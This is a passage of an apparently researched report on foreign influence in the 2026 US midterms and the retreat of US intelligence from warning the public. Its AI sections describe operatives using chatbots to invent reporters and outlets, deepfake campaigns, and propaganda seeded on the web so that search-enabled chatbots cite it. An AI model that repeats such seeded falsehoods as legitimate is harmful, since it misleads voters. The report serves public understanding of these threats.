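Each year the intelligence agencies publish an assessment of the main threats to the United States. In the March 2026 edition they did not mention foreign threats to American elections, the first such omission since Russia's operation in 2016, as Lyngaas reported. A year earlier, in the first assessment under Gabbard, they had warned that foreign powers would keep targeting American voters with disinformation and use AI to do it.

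The agencies may still have seen a threat, since they were assigning people to it that spring and officials choose what a public assessment covers. But the annual assessment was one of the few places where the public could read the agencies' joint view, and the Center was no longer there to publish its own.

House Democrats tried to get that view by other means in July. They won three amendments to the House committee's bill, according to CyberScoop. Himes's amendment would require the agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the 2026 midterms. Representative Jason Crow's would withhold part of ODNI's funding until Congress received overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections. Representative Chrissy Houlahan's would protect analysts from retaliation by agency leaders for working on foreign influence in elections. The Republican-led committee adopted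 all three, which suggests some Republicans also wanted the information. But given the usual timing of the defense act, Himes's requirement was unlikely to become law before the midterms.

### Fulton County and Puerto Rico

ODNI kept working on elections under Gabbard, but its most visible activity moved from foreign influence on voters to voting equipment and ballots, including those from the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won.

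In 2025 ODNI took voting machines from Puerto Rico. Gabbard testified that it did so at the request of W. Stephen Muldrow, the U.S. attorney there, and her office said it was looking for security vulnerabilities. According to the Brennan Center, Muldrow had promoted a debunked claim that Venezuela hacked Dominion voting machines in 2020. Puerto Rico uses machines from the same company, since renamed Liberty Vote. An ODNI official denied that the agency was looking for Venezuelan meddling. ODNI hired an outside company, Mojave Research, to analyze the machines and fired it after the company reportedly found no evidence of foreign tampering.

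In January 2026, FBI agents searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and seized ballots and tabulator tapes from 2020. The Brennan Center dates the search to February, but The Record correctly places it in January. A photograph showed Gabbard at the scene. She testified that she had not taken part and was there to observe "at the request of the president." She also suggested that she wanted to find out whether foreign adversaries could exploit voting systems.

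The Brennan Center objected that ODNI had shown no foreign link in either case. The Justice Department did not mention one in the affidavit it filed to justify the Georgia search. Members of Congress had also not received notice of a foreign intrusion into Georgia's 2020 election, which federal law would have required if the agencies had found one. In the Brennan Center's view, ODNI should act on evidence of foreign involvement, not go looking for it in domestic election offices. It added that other bodies already do this work, with the Election Assistance Commission overseeing the testing of voting machines, CISA helping to protect them and the FBI investigating break-ins.

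Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, defended Gabbard. He told The Record that "we're paying closer attention to the potential of a foreign adversary" interfering, and that the DNI should know what was taking place. He was less worried about a presidential election than about individual states and congressional districts, where he thought foreign adversaries could have "significant influence."

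Crawford reasonably argues that officials need not wait for an attack before looking for weaknesses, but his argument applies better to the Puerto Rico machines, which remain in use, than to paper ballots from an election held more than five years earlier. It also does not explain why ODNI should do this work. ODNI had complained in August 2025 that the Center duplicated other offices' work, yet ODNI was now doing work that was already the job of CISA and the Election Assistance Commission.

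The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill provides that the DNI "shall have no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions." The committee approved the bill 14 to 3, with every Republican in favor. The committee did not link the provision to Fulton County, and five Republican members described the bill's separate limits on domestic intelligence work as a response to abuses under Biden. The provision might not prohibit a DNI from only watching a search.

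### Gabbard, Pulte and Clayton

Gabbard resigned and left office in mid-June 2026. Trump nominated Jay Clayton, the U.S. attorney for the Southern District of New York, to replace her. Days earlier, Clayton had said on television that the country was "doing an absolutely terrible job" on election integrity. Trump then abruptly postponed Clayton's June 17 confirmation hearing and made Bill Pulte acting director. Trump told reporters that with Pulte in the job "you may find out some things about the rigged elections," the Brennan Center reported. Pulte already held a Senate-confirmed post, so he could have served through the midterms if the Senate had not confirmed anyone.

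Jay Clayton, the National Intelligence nominee, had his hearing on July 15. Democrats were concerned that he would use the position to undermine election security, according to *National Intelligence nominee Jay Clayton faces questions over potential election interference* (Burnett, 2026). CyberScoop reported that Clayton stressed he wanted to focus on sharing information about cyber threats, while some Republicans were pushing to shrink ODNI significantly.

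Clayton was still a nominee when the House committee approved its bill on July 20. In the Senate committee's report of August 5, five Republican senators referred to "DNI Walter 'Jay' Clayton," so the Senate appears to have confirmed him between those dates. ODNI therefore had three leaders in about two months. The DNI convenes the group that decides on public warnings, and the change from Pulte to Clayton came close to July 26, 100 days before the vote. ODNI had issued an update at the same point in 2024.

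## AI and foreign influence in the 2026 midterms

In September 2026, officials from ODNI, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA briefed the congressional intelligence committees on foreign threats to the midterms. Matishak reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026) that the officials planned two more classified reports before the vote but no public warnings. In 2024, ODNI and its partners sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. Voters in 2026 therefore learned about foreign operations mainly from AI companies, outside researchers, reporters and the Democrats on those committees.

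### What AI changes in an influence operation

A government that wants to sway voters abroad has to choose an audience, invent people and outlets that audience might trust, write in its language, make images and video, and get the material seen. AI can make each step cheaper, but the evidence that foreign governments are using it is much stronger for some steps than for others.

The best-documented example of choosing an audience comes from a Chinese firm. In August 2025, Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security published leaked documents showing that the firm had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and "thought leaders," CNN reported. The firm also appears to have targeted Taiwan's 2024 election with a wave of social media posts. The researchers saw this as part of an alarming advance in China's AI-powered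 influence work. But compiling profiles is only preparation, and CNN gave no example of the firm using the American ones in an operation.

AI companies have documented users' attempts to create fake people and outlets with their models. Anthropic described Russian and Iranian attempts to use its model Claude to build networks of fake social media profiles and news sites (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Bloomberg). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire employees to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The employees did not know whom they were working for. Because they are real people, checking whether they exist won't expose the operation.

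OpenAI's October report also described Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and who tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. About a dozen outlets around the world published the operation's work, most about the Iran war and some about US politics. Clemson's Darren Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic." ODNI had already caught Iran using AI to help write fake news articles in 2024, but legitimate editors accepting such articles is new.

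In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disabled accounts that used Claude to produce editorial content for Russian state media and distribute it to those outlets. Some of that content amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's 2025 parliamentary elections.

Deepfakes are the only AI method researchers have firmly tied to the midterms. Storm-1516, the Russian network behind the fake Pennsylvania ballot video of 2024, still hires actors, but Linvill told NPR that it now typically uses AI to swap their faces for someone else's. In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the research company Graphika said the Russian operations active in the midterms had also used AI-generated audio and impersonated politicians, celebrities and news outlets in elections in France, Germany and elsewhere that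 year.

Chatbots may not be much help to voters who want to check whether a suspicious clip is AI-generated. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, wrote that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

The evidence is weakest for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Bret Schafer, who directs research on information operations at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told Bloomberg that agents now make it easy to run a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to creating and distributing content. He did not cite a known operation. In October, Storm-1516 was still relying on ordinary bots and influencers to spread its videos.

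### Propaganda written for chatbots

Foreign influence operations can also try to reach people through chatbots. A chatbot with web search builds its answers from the pages it finds, so propagandists can publish many articles that few people will read, in the hope that chatbots will cite them.

CASM Technology, a laboratory that studies the integrity of online information, tested how well this works. Chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. The British think tank Demos published the results in July 2026. According to Drozdiak, CASM also found that Russian actors had chosen to target chatbots over traditional search.

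The one-in-six failure rate applies only to CASM's queries, not to everyday use, because the result depends heavily on the questions. A chatbot will do far worse on subjects that propagandists have covered heavily and everyone else has ignored than on a question about the weather. The figure also doesn't measure how many people ask such questions or believe the answers.

The Brennan Center's result on American elections was more reassuring. Ahmed wrote that the chatbots it tested consistently disputed common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The two findings are compatible because journalists and election officials have spent years debunking the voting machine story, so chatbots can find many corrections to it, whereas a new claim may have none. The Global Disinformation Index reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, reporting that chatbots can inadvertently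 draw on state media and foreign government sites, especially when little other information exists on a topic.

Drozdiak also attributes the problem to the many mainstream news organizations that block AI companies from copying their sites, which leaves propaganda with less competition. The potential audience is large, since roughly half of American adults now use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center.

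### The warnings about losing the Center

Critics had argued since January 2026 that AI made this a particularly bad time to lose the Center. Emerson Brooking told CNN that month that foreign governments would be able to "essentially whisper in the ear of anyone they target," and that Trump's team had deliberately dismantled many of the defenses. In the same report, Warner said the country was going into the election "with our guard down." General Tim Haugh, whom Trump had fired as head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command in April 2025, said the cuts had left the government with fewer ways to expose or punish foreign operations. A former senior FBI counterintelligence official worried that if Russia influenced the election again, "we won't know it until after the fact."

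By October, the warnings about AI had become more specific. Warner said AI tools could help foreign actors plan operations, identify audiences and make their interference more effective, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat." Schafer said, "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down."

The administration's own officials supported part of this argument. In the September briefings, they indicated that AI tools had allowed a wider variety of actors to run influence campaigns, including the Iran-backed Lebanese militia Hezbollah and groups with fewer resources. The Center had been responsible for deciding which operations deserved a warning, a job that grows with the number of operations.

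Even at full strength, the Center might have named the source of a fake video only after most of its audience had seen it. The office was small, and the notification framework could take up to a day even in an emergency. One of the fake videos that Storm-1516 released in October drew roughly 857,000 views in 24 hours.

### The administration's answer

White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Bloomberg that the administration was taking "decisive action to protect our elections." Her examples were prosecuting election crimes, strengthening the security of election infrastructure, and protecting vulnerable voters from fraud and coercion. None of these deals directly with foreign deepfakes about candidates. In January, Representative Rick Crawford had told CNN he was confident that ODNI and the intelligence agencies would "remain poised to assess and warn policymakers" about foreign influence.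 The agencies did brief policymakers, but Crawford had not mentioned warning the public.

Trump spoke about foreign threats to elections in a prime-time address in July 2026, but mostly about the 2020 election. He accused China of the "illicit acquisition of 220 million U.S. voter files," which he said might be the largest compromise of election data in history. Matishak noted that such voter data is publicly accessible in all 50 states, and that the documents the White House released revealed nothing new about weaknesses in election systems. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), wrote that China had acquired the voter rolls legally and that Trump gave no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots. Trump did not raise the matter publicly when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

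Trump's concern about the data has some basis. A foreign government can use even legally purchased voter files to choose targets, and Iran used voter data to intimidate Democrats in 2020. But that is a reason to watch for influence operations, which is the work Congress created the Center to do.

A better argument for the administration is that companies and outside researchers can expose many influence operations themselves. OpenAI caught the invented Iranian reporters without any published help from ODNI, and it could see what the operatives were typing into ChatGPT, which intelligence agencies normally can't. Linvill and several research groups attributed the October videos to Storm-1516 within days.

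But an AI company sees only how people use its own products, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't detect an operation that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), a Brennan Center analysis from September 25, says the threat reports of technology firms and independent monitors provide only "a glimpse" of how adversaries are changing tactics.

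Senior Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections said some of the companies were also less prepared than before. On October 20 they warned social media companies and AI developers of "backsliding" and asked for stronger safeguards against foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026). Companies had relied partly on the government for leads. Both industry and the states reported getting less federal help before the midterms (DiMolfetta, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, 2026).

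### What foreign governments did

The intelligence agencies sent Congress a classified assessment of the midterms in October, and Himes and Warner described it to reporters on October 21. Himes said Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were trying to influence voters, according to *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026). Both men stressed that the assessment showed no country trying to hack election infrastructure or change votes. Himes said he had seen no sign of "either the capability or the intent" to do so.

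Anonymous sources familiar with US intelligence gave Bloomberg a similar account six days earlier. They called Russia the most aggressive. One said Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, that China was targeting races relevant to US-China policy, and that Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said China opposes political disinformation.

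Accounts differ slightly on whether Russia was targeting Democrats as such. Warner stressed that Russia had spread disinformation to undermine Democrats in every election cycle since 2016. NPR, reporting on the same roundtable, wrote that, according to the assessment, Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Both accounts may be true if the candidates who had backed Ukraine in the contested races were mostly Democrats.

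Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether foreign actors were using AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere. Leah Siskind, who studies AI at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, pointed to Russia's record in Europe and asked, "Why wouldn't they be doing the same in the US?" That is a reasonable guess about planning, but there were actual examples of AI-made content.

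The best-documented example began on Tuesday, October 20, when an X account created the month before posted two videos with a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. Graphika judged that the makers had probably used AI. NPR reported how the videos spread:

1. A network of 15 accounts that Linvill flagged as bots shared the post immediately.
2. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. Researchers said all three had amplified Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships.
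3. Other accounts then pushed those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.
4. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones. The other two had taken down their posts.

The count of 857,000 views came from Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. It is high for a video from an account with few followers, but it does not measure how many viewers were American voters or how many believed the accusation.

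Other operations ran at the same time. Deepfake celebrities had been telling Americans for weeks not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). On October 28, the AP reported on videos, probably Russian, that misused real people's names and photographs to spread disinformation about two Democratic Senate candidates. MPR News carried the story as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

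Meduza's headline cited US intelligence in attributing the celebrity videos to Russia, but the intelligence agencies had not announced this themselves. Meduza was relying on what Warner and Himes had told Politico about a Russian campaign against congressional candidates. In 2024, ODNI, the FBI and CISA issued a joint statement within about a day of the Pennsylvania video. A Republican voter has more reason to discount a warning about videos attacking Democrats when it comes from two Democrats than when it comes from the agencies, even if the warning is correct.

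### Congress heard more and the states heard less

Warner and Himes said their access to intelligence had improved under Jay Clayton, as DiMolfetta reported in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). In September, Himes had already secured a commitment that the agencies would update his committee on foreign threats in real time through Election Day, and Crawford arranged another briefing for late October. This was an improvement on the spring, although the committees' first full threat report, due in May (180 days before the vote), had arrived about four months late.

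Two days before the election, however, CNN reported that federal channels for telling state and local election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). CNN had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts, who said the intelligence agencies were still tracking Russia, China and Iran but that cuts had made it much harder for officials to pass the information on. Warner had predicted this problem in the spring.

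The administration tried to rebuild some of this help. On September 24, 40 days before the vote, CISA published a plan describing threats to election systems and the services the agency would offer. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised it by mid-August. In *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*, Swenson (2026) reports that election officials had argued such efforts were "too little, too late," and that some had already paid for private services. By then, CISA had lost about 1,000 employees and had not had a Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. Swenson's list of threats from the plan includes software vulnerabilities, hacked voter databases, insiders and bomb threats, but not foreign propaganda.

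Himes and Warner also worried that Trump himself would allege foreign interference to discredit a bad result. They asked Clayton and CIA Director John Ratcliffe to be available on Election Day so the two lawmakers could quickly check any such claim against the intelligence. Bis replied that Trump had "done more than any other President" to ensure free and fair elections, according to NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026).

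### Election Day and after

November 3 was fairly quiet. A bomb threat briefly forced an Ohio polling place to move voting outdoors, and equipment problems in New York and Florida prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, DiMolfetta reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (2026). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation that day, according to DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026).

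That last finding is encouraging but provisional. Researchers had expected Storm-1516 and similar groups to spread false claims about voting and ballot processing around Election Day, and an operation can run for hours or days before anyone reports it. By early December, no major operation from the days around the vote appeared to have come to light, and ODNI did not appear to have issued a public warning about one. There is therefore no federal response to compare with 2024's for speed.

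Nobody has produced evidence that foreign influence changed whether or how Americans voted in 2026. Such evidence would be hard to get. Lindsay notes that too many things affect a voter's decision to isolate the effect of one influence campaign, and Drozdiak adds that some operations target opinion on a broad subject, such as support for Ukraine, rather than a particular race. Linvill is skeptical that propaganda converts many people. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, though he thinks propaganda can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thinks posts in the final stretch before the election are meant less to change minds than to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear.

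An official review may come later. Executive Order 13848, which Trump signed in 2018, directs the DNI to assess foreign interference within 45 days after a federal election. It is unclear whether the order still applies, but if it does, the assessment is due by December 18, 2026. Matishak describes the reviews after the 2020 and 2022 elections as required by Congress, so one may be due even if the order no longer applies.

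The public could still wait a long time to read it. The agencies released their review of the 2022 midterms in December 2023, more than a year after the vote. They finished the classified review of the 2024 election in 2025 and were supposed to declassify it that year, but had not done so by late September 2026. According to Matishak's sources, the agencies found that Russia ran the largest influence effort of 2024, in Trump's favor, and found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered.
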